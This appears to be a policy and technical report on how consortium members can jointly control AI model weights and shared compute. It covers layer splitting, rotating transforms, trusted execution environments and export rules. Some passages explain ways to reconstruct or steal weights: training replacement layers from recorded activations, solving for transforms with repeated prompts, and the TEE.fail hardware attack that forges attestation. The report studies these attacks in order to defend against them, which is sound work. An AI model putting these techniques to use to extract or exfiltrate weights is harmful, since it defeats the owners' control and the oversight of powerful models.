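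The size of the missing part made little difference. The hardness barely changed when the team varied the width of AlexNet's layers, even though the largest version had about seven times as many weights as the smallest. The type and position of the missing layer could matter much more. In A3C, one of the game-playing programs, the first layer has 8,192 weights and a later layer has 1,179,648, 144 times as many. Yet the best retraining method needed about 66% of the original steps to replace the first layer and only 33% to replace the later one. Giving each consortium member an equal number of weights therefore doesn't necessarily give them equal control over the model.

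The attacker also needed fewer steps if it kept its records. Rainbow, another of the game players, stores its past experience and learns from it. An attacker that kept this store needed roughly 40% to 50% of the original steps, compared with about 70% for one that lost it.

It's hard to say what these results mean for today's language models. The largest of these networks had about 55 million weights, and the team removed one part of each and tried only four retraining methods. They stress that a faster method probably exists, so their results are upper bounds on how hard it is to complete a network. An attacker today could also fill the gap with layers from an openly released model, or train on answers saved from the shared one. ResNet50 was easier to complete than AlexNet when a lower standard of performance was enough, probably because its skip connections, which carry information around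 layers, spread what the network has learned over many of them. Language models have skip connections too, which is some reason to expect that they are also easy to complete roughly. But their training data and training runs cost far more, so even a small fraction of the original cost could be more than many members could afford.

Martic and colleagues also mention the danger that an attacker may have recorded activations. In their example, Bob receives the output of Alice's layer for every input. If he also knows the inputs, he can train a replacement layer directly on the input-output pairs. In the worst case, Alice holds only a language model's embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Bob then hardly needs to train at all, because he can submit every token once and record the output. Members should therefore avoid splits that leave anyone with only a simple first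 or last layer.

### Unextractable Protocol Models

Splitting by layers has another problem if the holders change over time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that a large, mostly anonymous group trains and runs together over the internet. The model is split into a chain of stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and several participants run copies of each stage. An attacker with too few machines to hold every stage at once can still collect them all by repeatedly leaving, rejoining under a new name and receiving a different stage.

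The defence is to keep changing the stages so that parts copied at different times don't fit together. For example, suppose two neighbouring stages each multiply their input by a single weight, 6 in the first and 5 in the second, so together they multiply by 30. The first stage picks a random number, say 2, and sends it to the second. The first then multiplies its weight by 2 to get 12, the second divides its weight by 2 to get 2.5, and both delete the random number. Together they still multiply by 30. Later they do the same with 5, and their weights become 60 and 0.5. An attacker who copied the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second change has weights of 12 and 0.5, which together multiply by 6 instead of 30.

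In a real model, the random numbers are random invertible matrices. At each boundary, the protocol multiplies the last weight matrix of one stage by a matrix T and the first weight matrix of the next stage by T⁻¹, so that the two cancel. To join parts from different times, an attacker needs the product of all the transforms in between. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this product is a matrix with about four million entries. Neighbours see each transform as they apply it, which would let an attacker join parts one step apart, so newcomers must wait two steps before they receive a stage.

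Long and colleagues work out how likely an attacker is to succeed if the protocol assigns stages at random. Let p be the attacker's share of all the machines, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of time steps. Without the transforms, the attacker needs to hold each stage at some point:

probability = [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

With the transforms, it needs every stage within some window of three consecutive steps:

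probability ≈ 1 − (1 − q^S)^(T − 2), where q = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R)

Suppose the attacker has 0.1% of the machines, there are ten stages with ten copies each, and the transforms change every 30 seconds. Without the transforms, the attacker has a better than 99.9% chance of collecting the whole model within 1,000 steps, or about eight hours. With them, the chance is about one in two billion after a million steps, which is almost a year. The second estimate holds only if some weights in each stage depend on the transforms at both of its ends. Skip connections ensure this in a transformer. In networks without them, the attacker can match up one pair of neighbouring stages at a time, and with the same numbers would almost certainly succeed within the year.

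In tests on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion, 10,000 rounds of transforms left the quality of the models' predictions practically unchanged. With lower-precision numbers, rounding errors built up and eventually ruined the models, unless each participant also kept a high-precision copy of its weights to apply the transforms to. At one transform every 30 seconds, the overhead was about 3% in response time, 0.1% in network traffic and 10% in chip memory. When training smaller GPT-2 models, the overhead was 1.6% in time and under 1% in memory. These overheads are tiny compared with those of MPC, but the team simulated everything on single machines, so real network delays would add to them.

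They also tried to repair a model stitched together from mismatched parts, which at first predicted text no better than an untrained network. Training it to a perplexity of 20 (lower perplexity means better text prediction) took at least 60% of the tokens needed to reach that level from scratch. For a perplexity of 17, it took about 80%.

### From an anonymous crowd to a few known members

Most of these results change when the crowd is replaced by a consortium of four, most obviously because each member holds a large share of the machines. Suppose four members have a quarter each, there is one copy of each of ten stages, and the protocol keeps reassigning stages at random. The second formula then gives any one member a better than 98% chance of collecting the whole model within eight hours. This case is outside the conditions that Long and colleagues assume, but it still shows that a small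 consortium should fix who holds which layers and never rotate them.

Once each member's part is fixed, no member ever receives another's layers, so the attack that the transforms were designed to stop is no longer possible. The transforms are still useful against theft, because a hacker who breaks into one member in January and another in June gets parts that don't fit together. They could also help when a member leaves. If the others have a spare copy of that member's layers and keep applying transforms, the copy it took will no longer fit their parts, which is close to recalling the file.

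Both benefits depend on everyone deleting old transforms and copies. A participant in an anonymous crowd sees the transforms at its boundary only while it holds the stage, but in a consortium the same neighbours see all of them for years and could log every one. A thief who finds such a log, or a set of dated backups, can work out how to join the parts.

The other defences also weaken. If the same input passes through the model at two different times, an attacker that has recorded the activations each time can solve for the missing product of transforms. Long and colleagues consider this impractical with many participants, because the protocol spreads inputs randomly over many copies of the model and inputs rarely repeat. But a consortium member with an ordinary account can send the same prompts again. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a few long prompts could be enough, since each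 token supplies one equation and the attacker needs 2,048 independent equations.

The 60% figure doesn't apply here either. Long and colleagues treated every layer as a separate stage, so their stitched model had a mismatch at every layer boundary. A model divided among three members would have only two mismatches, which would probably take much less work to repair. Nobody seems to have measured how much less, and a consortium would need that measurement, as well as tests on larger models, before relying on the method.

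### Collusion, refusal and drop-outs

Any scheme of joint consent fails if enough members collude. With two-of-three secret sharing, any two members can recover the secret without the third's knowledge, and MPC built on the same shares fails in the same way. A group smaller than the threshold, however, learns nothing. Splitting by layers has no such threshold. Two of three members who pool their layers hold most of a working model and have to replace only the third member's part, for perhaps 40% of the original training cost or much less. A member that joins a three-way split should therefore assume that the other two can eventually manage without it, and ask what that would cost them.

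Requiring every member's consent also means that any member can stop the system, deliberately or through a power cut. Suppose each of three members is online 99% of the time and their failures are independent. A model that needs all three is down for about 260 hours a year, compared with less than three hours if any two are enough. That difference would matter to a hospital that uses the model to read scans, but a partner withholding its layers during a fee dispute would be an even greater worry.

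Two-of-three consent is also possible with layers. If the model is divided into three parts, and the first member holds parts 1 and 2, the second holds parts 2 and 3, and the third holds parts 1 and 3, any two members can run it together. But each member then holds two thirds of the model and needs to replace only one part to run it alone, so the arrangement is more reliable but protects less well against any single member. MPC avoids this trade-off because a single share is useless however many members there are, but few hospitals would accept its current speed.

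A member might also permanently delete its part, and the others would then have to replace it through model completion, the same method an attacker would use. A split that makes the attack harder therefore also makes recovery more expensive. An encrypted backup of the whole model, with the key secret-shared among the members, would help. Opening the backup should require a higher threshold than daily use, since whoever opens it gets readable weights. The consortium's constitution should set out how members vote on this and other decisions.

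### Harm that every member approves

Joint consent stops a member from using the model alone, but it doesn't stop a harmful use that all of them approve, perhaps unknowingly. A member that runs the middle layers receives activations, which are long lists of numbers, and can't simply read the request in them. Das and colleagues note that attackers have reconstructed inputs from similar activations, so the arrangement isn't reliably private either. To judge each request, members would need to see the prompt, but a hospital may not be allowed to show its patients' notes to a foreign cyber agency. In practice, the members would probably agree on a list of accounts and permitted purposes and let their machines approve every request that matches. The protection would then come mostly from that list and from whoever checks requests against it.

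Splitting a model's weights among members does not prevent misuse that they all knowingly approve. For example, three intelligence agencies that share a model able to find software flaws could agree to use it against a fourth country's power grid. Splitting the weights could even make outside scrutiny harder. Long and colleagues warn that nobody can inspect or disable the full weights of an unextractable model, because nobody holds them, and that this could help people host harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model together and keep logs that outsiders can check. If all the participants are involved in the misuse, only the logs can help, and these may be unreliable because the same participants write them.

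## Running a model on another member's hardware

Splitting a model among members either slows it down a lot or leaves each of them with working parts of it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) allows a simpler arrangement, in which one member (the operator) runs the whole model on chips in its own data centre and another member decides whether it may run. The operator can't read the weights as long as the hardware works as its makers intend and nobody physically tampers with it. The second condition is harder to rely on, especially if the operator answers to a foreign government.

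### How the developer releases the key

The trusted execution environments (TEEs) that matter most for large models protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the operator's server. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends the protection to the graphics chips, which do most of the model's computation.

In the invented consortium, the developer wants its model to run in the foreign operator's data centre. The process goes roughly like this:

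1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the operator, which stores it without the key.
2. The operator starts a protected virtual machine. The processor creates a new key to encrypt that machine's memory, and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each layer of software as it loads.
3. The developer sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report containing the hashes, the random number and a public key that the protected machine has just created. The graphics chip supplies its own report.
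4. The developer checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates, and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts.
5. If everything matches, the developer uses the public key from the report to encrypt the key to the weights, and sends it. Only the protected machine can open it.
6. The protected machine decrypts the weights inside its own memory and passes them to the graphics chip over an encrypted link.

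Steps 3 and 4 are called attestation. If the operator adds a line of code that copies the weights to a disk, the hash changes and the developer withholds the key. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains why the report needs more than hashes. The random number shows that the report is fresh, so the operator can't reuse one from before it changed the software. The public key ties the report to a particular machine. Without it, the operator could forward a genuine report from a protected server and have the developer's key delivered to an ordinary one. When the protected machine stops, its memory key disappears, so the operator has to ask the developer for its key again to restart the model.

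A hash identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is safe. If the approved software lets an administrator log in remotely, the administrator can change things after the developer has checked the report. Someone has to read the code for such openings and then confirm that the hash matches the code they read. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, so that anyone who compiles the published code gets the same hash. The hospital could then pay an auditor to check the code and the hash before it sends any patient notes. Nobody outside the chip maker can do the same for the chip's firmware, which is closed. An attacker might also exploit a bug in approved software after launch without changing the hash.

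The scheme depends on secret numbers inside each chip, which the manufacturer vouches for. Trask and colleagues say that the operator and the manufacturer would have to collude to break it, so customers can trust it if they think collusion is unlikely. That seems reasonable for two independent companies, but less so if the same government can give orders to both, as when a European developer rents Intel and NVIDIA chips from an American operator.

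### What the key holder controls

Whoever holds the key decides which machines may run the model and with what software. A developer with the key can refuse any setup that lacks the developer's own query limits and logging, even though the machine is in another country. The operator can still switch the machine off, which according to Trask and colleagues is the only special privilege the hosting party needs.

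Withholding the key doesn't stop a model that is already running, because the protected machine has a copy. The developer could make it possible to stop the model by writing the software to request permission again every day and erase the weights from memory if it receives no reply. But a quarrel between the developer and the operator could then leave the hospital without its scan reader within a day, so the hospital should ask for a notice period.

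A consortium may not want its developer to have that much power. In model locking, the weights stay encrypted until a designated party, such as an oversight body, allows the model to run. The body could release the key only for software versions it had tested. It would need a reliable automated service to answer requests, since a server may have to restart at any hour. It would also become a target for thieves and for any government that could order it to hand over the key.

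A more basic problem is that the lock doesn't bind a developer that still has a readable copy of the weights, because it can run that copy elsewhere without asking. To bind the developer too, the members would have to train the model inside a TEE from the start and make sure no readable copy ever left it. They would need to agree on this before training, while the developer still needs the others' money or chips.

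Alternatively, several members can hold shares of the key, as with the encrypted backup that the members of a split model might keep. Each member checks the attestation report for itself and sends its share directly to the protected machine, which assembles the key. The operator never sees the key, so the members can approve a run without giving the operator the weights. Enough members could still collude to rebuild the key elsewhere, but they would also need the encrypted file, so the operator shouldn't give the key holders copies of it.

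### How much speed the protection costs

With the right software, TEEs now slow large models only slightly, so performance is no longer an easy reason to dismiss them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests several models on a server with eight B200 chips, with the protection on and then off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells the technology, so they have an interest in showing a small slowdown, but they also report unfavorable results.

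| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Model with 229 billion parameters, four chips | About 1.5% |
| Same model, eight chips | About 3% |
| One chip, patched software | Under 1% |
| One chip, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight chips, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |

The chips calculate almost as fast with the protection on. Most of the large slowdown on one chip comes from the way standard software handles communication. Each command from the processor to the graphics chip takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step in generating text, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step and cut output from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179. Standard software can also make the chip wait while each new token travels back to the processor. Bundling the commands and copying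 the tokens in the background removes nearly all of this delay.

With several chips, the remaining performance loss comes mostly from encrypting the traffic between them, which is heaviest while the model reads the prompt. Long answers spread that overhead over more tokens. For the large model on eight chips, the loss fell from about 14% with 256-token answers to about 1% with 2,048-token answers. A hospital that wants one-line answers about long notes would probably see a greater slowdown than a chatbot company.

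Asad and Grunseid did not test security or measure how long it takes to start a protected machine and check its report. They also used only one server. Chips in different servers normally exchange data by a fast direct route, which the protection blocks, so the biggest models could slow down more. Trask and colleagues list protected clusters of many servers as future work.

The B200 belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found losses of 4% to 8% on the H100, from the earlier Hopper generation. The losses shrank as inputs grew longer and the chip handled more of them at once. Either figure is tiny next to the slowdown from running a large model under cryptography alone, which is a thousandfold or more, so speed is not a good reason for a consortium to reject TEEs.

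### Two trials between organisations

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested whether two organisations could use a TEE to evaluate a model without showing each other their secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic was to keep the model's weights private and the institute was to keep its biology questions private. The test used public stand-ins for both. The model was GPT-2, an old and small language model from OpenAI, and the questions came from the CAMEL Biology dataset.

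*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the protected machine, which ran on Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. Each side first supplied a fake version of its asset so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the real one. Both sides then reviewed and signed all the code the machine would run, so Anthropic saw the institute's evaluation code and the researcher saw the model's architecture. After the run, the machine sent the results only to the researcher who had started it, erased what it held and shut down.

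Beers and Toner say that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the data were in place. By the team's own account, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer and the run. Most of the time was spent getting people to agree, even though the test used only five rows of data and involved no real secrets. With a dangerous model and classified questions, legal review alone would presumably take weeks.

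The trial therefore showed that two organisations could jointly approve a computation and have the hardware carry it out. It didn't test whether either would trust the hardware with something valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges this and describes a later trial that went further.

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight but proprietary Google DeepMind model. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own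 prompts about harmful content in the local context.

Each side also had code it didn't want to show the other. OpenMined's software lets a party hide parts of its code, and checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues admit that this didn't fully work for Gemini. The model relied on proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so nobody could inspect or check all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google also hosted the machine in its cloud, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation report.

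The evaluators therefore had to trust Google for much of what attestation should have let them check. They were probably still better protected than with an ordinary API, since Google would have had to subvert its own system to read the prompts. Like the hospital in the invented consortium, they were sending private data to someone else's machine. Google didn't face the developer's worry about putting weights on another member's hardware, because its weights stayed in its own cloud. Neither trial put valuable weights on a foreign partner's servers.

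### What happens if the operator tampers with the server

A developer that sends its weights abroad assumes that the operator won't open the server and attach equipment to it. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack, TEE.fail, that made this assumption look much riskier. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put a comparable setup at around $170,000. The attacker also needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a data-centre operator has.

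The team extracted an Intel processor's secret attestation key from a machine whose security status was fully up to date, which let them sign false attestation reports. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check for graphics chips while running programs with no protection, and extracted secret keys from a protected machine on one of AMD's newest processors. An operator using these attacks would pass every check in step 4 of the walkthrough above, and the developer would send its key to a machine that the operator could read.

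Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gave the same answer, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. This position is consistent with the TEEs' design. The chip makers built them for data centres whose operators keep intruders away from the servers, and they may work well against that threat. But a consortium wants protection from the operator itself, and the chip makers never promised to stop an operator who physically tampers with the hardware.

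No real fix has appeared for the affected chips. Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated that it can't update the memory encryption in current processors, and they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. Intel (2026) describes an integrity mode, available on some chips, that detects tampering with data in memory. This should help against attacks that change data, but TEE.fail mainly depends on observing data, so the mode alone probably wouldn't stop it.

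Customers have instead started to check where the hardware is. Some blockchain services, which let strangers contribute servers, are starting to check that a server is in a secure cloud facility or that its processor is on a list of those known to be in safe places. A consortium could do this more easily because it has few sites. An inspector could record the identity of every processor at installation, and the developer would release keys only to those processors. This would stop someone with a compromised chip elsewhere from posing as the operator. It would not protect against an attack by the operator itself, because the listed processors are in the operator's own building.

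### When the host is a state

As with licensed copies, a contract restrains a company more than it restrains a state. Cameras, outside inspections and heavy penalties are probably enough to protect many models hosted by commercial operators. A state, or an operator that takes orders from one, could also easily afford an attack far more sophisticated than one that costs $1,000.

Periodic inspections would help least. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, so an inspector who visits once a month could easily miss it. Inspectors would be more useful at installation and during repairs, when someone has a legitimate reason to open the server.

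Sealed cabinets and other tamper-evident enclosures would reveal that someone had opened a server, unless the host could forge the seals. But the developer might discover the break-in only after the weights were gone. An enclosure that erases its cryptographic keys as soon as someone opens it would be much better. Building one for an AI server is harder than building one for a small device, because servers produce a lot of heat and technicians have to repair them. A state could also buy several of the enclosures and practise breaking into them.

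Guards from the other members could watch the servers around the clock and cut the power at the first sign of trouble, which would destroy the keys in the protected machines' memory. But the host state controls the guards' visas and the police outside, so it could expel them. To prepare for this, the consortium could require the guards to confirm every few hours that all is well. If a confirmation didn't arrive, the machines' permission would expire and they would erase the weights. A state that openly seized the building would then probably get encrypted files and idle chips, unless it reached the servers before the permission ran out.

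Guards and automatic expiry together give the developer the most protection, but a host could still secretly get around them by bribing a guard or altering the servers before they reach the site. The developer might never find out. A foreign intelligence service with a small budget would struggle to do this, but the host's own service would have the advantage of working at home for as long as the consortium lasts.

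So a developer should be reluctant to let a foreign state host a model if it could not accept that state obtaining it. This rule is milder than the one for readable copies because a TEE and guards make theft harder and riskier, and some developers will reasonably accept the remaining risk for an older model. For a newer model, the developer could keep a few layers on its own machines so that a successful attack would yield only part of the model, but splitting the model makes it slower and protects it incompletely.

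### Queries that the operator can't see

A TEE doesn't affect what people ask the model to do, so it doesn't prevent distillation or misuse by approved users. It may make misuse harder to notice, because the operator can no longer read the queries, and neither can the developer unless the software reports them. The hospital will consider this privacy a benefit, because the queries contain its patients' notes.

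The members can put some of the checks inside the protected machine. The key holder can refuse to release the key unless the software includes a filter that rejects certain requests and a log that only an agreed auditor can decrypt. Attestation would let every member confirm that the software included both, but they would have to test separately how well the filter worked. The national cyber agency would need a more permissive filter than the hospital because it studies attacks. The agency's version of the software would have a different hash, so the key holder could approve that version only on the agency's machines.

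## Who hosts, operates and may switch off shared compute

A key holder can decide what software runs on a protected machine, but it can't make anyone supply the building, the chips or the electricity. Several parties control those, and people discussing who "owns" the compute tend to lump these parties together. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that when US regulators wrote rules for foreign data centres in January 2025, they recognised that different companies may own the data centre, guard it, own the chips, run its computer security and use the computing power.

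Suppose the invented consortium's operator has its data centre in Malaysia, a Malaysian leasing company owns the chips, and the chips need a US export licence. The table shows what each party could see, stop or divert, where diverting compute means giving unauthorised users access to it.

| Role | In the example | Can see | Can stop | Can divert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Malaysia | Power use, chip imports, anything its law can demand | The whole site | Chips, by seizing them |
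| Owner | Leasing company | Payments; whatever the lease lets it inspect | The lease, if the operator defaults | Chips, by leasing them to someone else |
| Operator with administrator rights | Data-centre operator | Each customer's usage; the content of jobs, unless a TEE hides it | Any job, within seconds | Computing time, by selling it to others |
| Tenant | Developer | Its own jobs | Its own jobs and its users' accounts | Computing time, by running jobs for others |
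| Licensing government | United States | Export records; suppliers' checks on customers | New chips; by law, some uses of old ones | Nothing directly |

Renting chips out by the hour is an easier way to divert them than trucking them away, and it is harder to notice because the chips stay where inspectors expect to find them.

The hospital has a contract only with the developer, but it depends on all five parties. Each can interrupt its scan reader sooner or later, and none can guarantee that it keeps running. A second data centre would protect only against risks it didn't share with the first. Another building with the same operator would protect against a fire but not a fee dispute, and another Malaysian operator would not protect against a change in Malaysian law. The licensing government is the hardest party to replace, because nearly any alternative would still use American-designed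 chips.

A US export licence can set conditions on who uses a chip, but it doesn't let the US government turn the chip off remotely. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, licences for certain chips bound for China require the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### Public compute that many users share

In public programmes, the body that allocates computing time is often separate from the one that runs the machines. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives Europe's EuroHPC and the US National AI Research Resource as examples of publicly funded pools, and analyses such pools using Elinor Ostrom's research on shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that tie what members take to what they contribute, and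 penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence. Computing time needs such rules more than model weights do, because an hour that one member uses is unavailable to the others.

EuroHPC is a joint body of the EU, European states and industry associations. It helps buy supercomputers that national centres house and operate. It allocates the EU's share of the computing time, which depends on how much of the cost the EU paid. The countries that paid the rest allocate their own shares. Its AI Factories, centres built around these machines, offer computing time and technical help to researchers, start-ups and small companies. Applicants must describe their project and justify the time they request, and a large training run requires a more detailed application than a short trial.

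The American programme, which began as a pilot under the National Science Foundation in January 2024, relies more on machines owned by others. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing time. American researchers and teachers apply with a short proposal, and the programme matches successful applicants with a contributor.

Supercomputing centres normally keep users apart with file permissions and a scheduler, a program that gives each job its own processors for a set time. This prevents research groups from reading each other's files, but an administrator can still read them all. That is adequate for open science but not for hospital records. The American pilot has a separate track for research that needs more privacy and security.

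A private consortium could follow the European model and allot computing time in proportion to what each member pays. A member that paid 30% of the cost of 1,000 chips would get about 2.6 million chip-hours a year. The members would also need a rule for unused hours, because a member could otherwise sell them to a customer the others would have refused.

### Renting chips that a company may not buy

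US export controls had the same weakness. They restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a company in Shanghai can train a model remotely on chips in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, concluded in 2009 that they did not cover providing computing power over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. On this view, the provider is not exporting anything because it ships nothing to the customer.

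National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips while data centres there supplied computing power to China. Some chips were probably smuggled onwards, but companies had little reason to smuggle them when they could apparently rent access to them legally.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement covers direct and indirect access, and BIS will decide on applications case by case.

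"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 NVIDIA H100 or H200 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would do about 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. BIS's threshold is far below what leading developers use, but a company just under it could still train a model near the EU's threshold in about a year.

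After delivery, if a data centre starts selling this much computing power to a restricted company, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer also needs a licence. Data centres that did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts.

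Using an intermediary doesn't avoid the requirement. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS's explanation of the rule extends it to a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. It is unclear whether answering a Chinese customer's queries would count as providing a model. Exporters have to find out how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't tell them, BIS will presume the exporters knew of a violation, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

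According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If three members pooled their data centres and each let the same Chinese company use 300 H100s, they would exceed the threshold together, even though each would be under it alone. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators would apparently stay under the threshold at every operator, though it would have trouble training one large model that way.

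### The five added countries and the repealed rule

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says these reports are monthly and must identify the parties, their ultimate parents, and the quantity and performance of the chips. American operators must still meet the remote-access requirement.

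Finally, BIS repealed the diffusion rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. That rule would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Large operators with a global authorisation would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The new rule depends less on where the chips are and more on who uses them, and it has no equivalent control on weights. The developer in the example therefore no longer risks needing a licence under the diffusion rule to send its encrypted file to Malaysia.

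Suppliers now need a licence to send the Malaysian operator more chips, but they only have to file reports to supply an American competitor nearby. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the same two-tier effect in Singapore. Members may respond by choosing an American operator. That would save them paperwork, but it would put the operator under the jurisdiction of the government that issues the licences. That government could then both block new chips and order the operator to stop work.

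If the developer trains models for a Chinese client on the operator's chips and passes the threshold, the operator may need a licence for that work. The hospital could then lose capacity because of a contract it didn't know about. The consortium agreement should require members to disclose such work or do it on separate, unlinked machines.

Host states are also intervening. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company under investigation over alleged diversion of NVIDIA chips, and six related entities. Malaysia's trade ministry then had data-centre operators told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). The trade minister has also said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia says it won't serve as a channel for evasion,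 but it was presumably also responding to BIS's threat of import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

The rule may not survive in full. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it, since BIS had backed a bill to expand its powers over remote access and Congress hasn't passed it. BIS also maintains that its existing controls already required a licence when a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions seem to have a fair complaint.

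### Rules built into the hardware

These controls depend on exporters asking questions and operators answering them honestly. Hardware could enforce some of the rules directly. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose adding two parts to an AI accelerator, such as a graphics chip, and call the result a flexHEG.

The first part is a guarantee processor, a secure chip that monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against a set of rules. In the strongest proposed design, the chip sits on the data path into the accelerator, possibly inside the network card. It can then block a forbidden job without anyone having to trust the accelerator itself.

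The second part is a secure enclosure around both chips. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what the chips did in the past. To guarantee what they will do in the future, the enclosure would have to permanently disable the accelerator when someone breaks in. Otherwise, an owner that no longer cares about getting caught could open it and disconnect the guarantee processor.

A consortium might use flexHEGs to limit training in roughly this way:

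1. The members agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations on the shared chips without a vote.
2. Enough members sign the rule with their private keys. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures and installs the rule.
3. The operator starts a training run. The guarantee processors communicate over encrypted links and add up the operations across all the chips.
4. When the total reaches the limit, which would take 1,000 H100s about a month, the processors block the run until they receive a signed approval.

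Without seeing the developer's code or data, the members would learn that the run had stayed within the limit. They could also change the limit later, since the guarantee processor accepts updates from the agreed signatories. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong high-level support.

A simpler version might work on existing chips. Modified firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, could make a chip stop working unless it regularly received authorisation from its manufacturer or a regulator. This would be quicker to deploy but would rely on the limited physical security of current hardware.

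### Who would hold the signing keys

If n members hold keys and a new rule needs k signatures, any k members can impose a rule on the others, and any n − k + 1 can block one. With four members and three required signatures, any three can impose a rule on the fourth, and any two can block it. If all four must sign, each has a veto.

A veto does little damage if the old rules remain in force. But if the chips run on permissions that expire, a consortium that requires unanimous renewal lets any member shut them down by refusing to renew, perhaps without intending to give members that power. The members need to decide what happens when they disagree, which may matter more than how many of them must approve a decision.

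*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers supermajorities, updates that expire, and a baseline set of rules to fall back on. For the hospital, a sensible baseline would let the existing model keep answering queries while members argued about new training.

States could share keys in the same way. The main argument is that a country that buys the chips already depends on decisions in which it has no vote, because one American company designs most of them and one government licenses their export. Holding a key would give the country some say over the rules in the hardware, though not over the export licence. Petrie and Aarne add that rival states may not find an inspector they would all allow to look closely at their AI programmes. They might agree more easily to a device that reports only whether a rule was kept.

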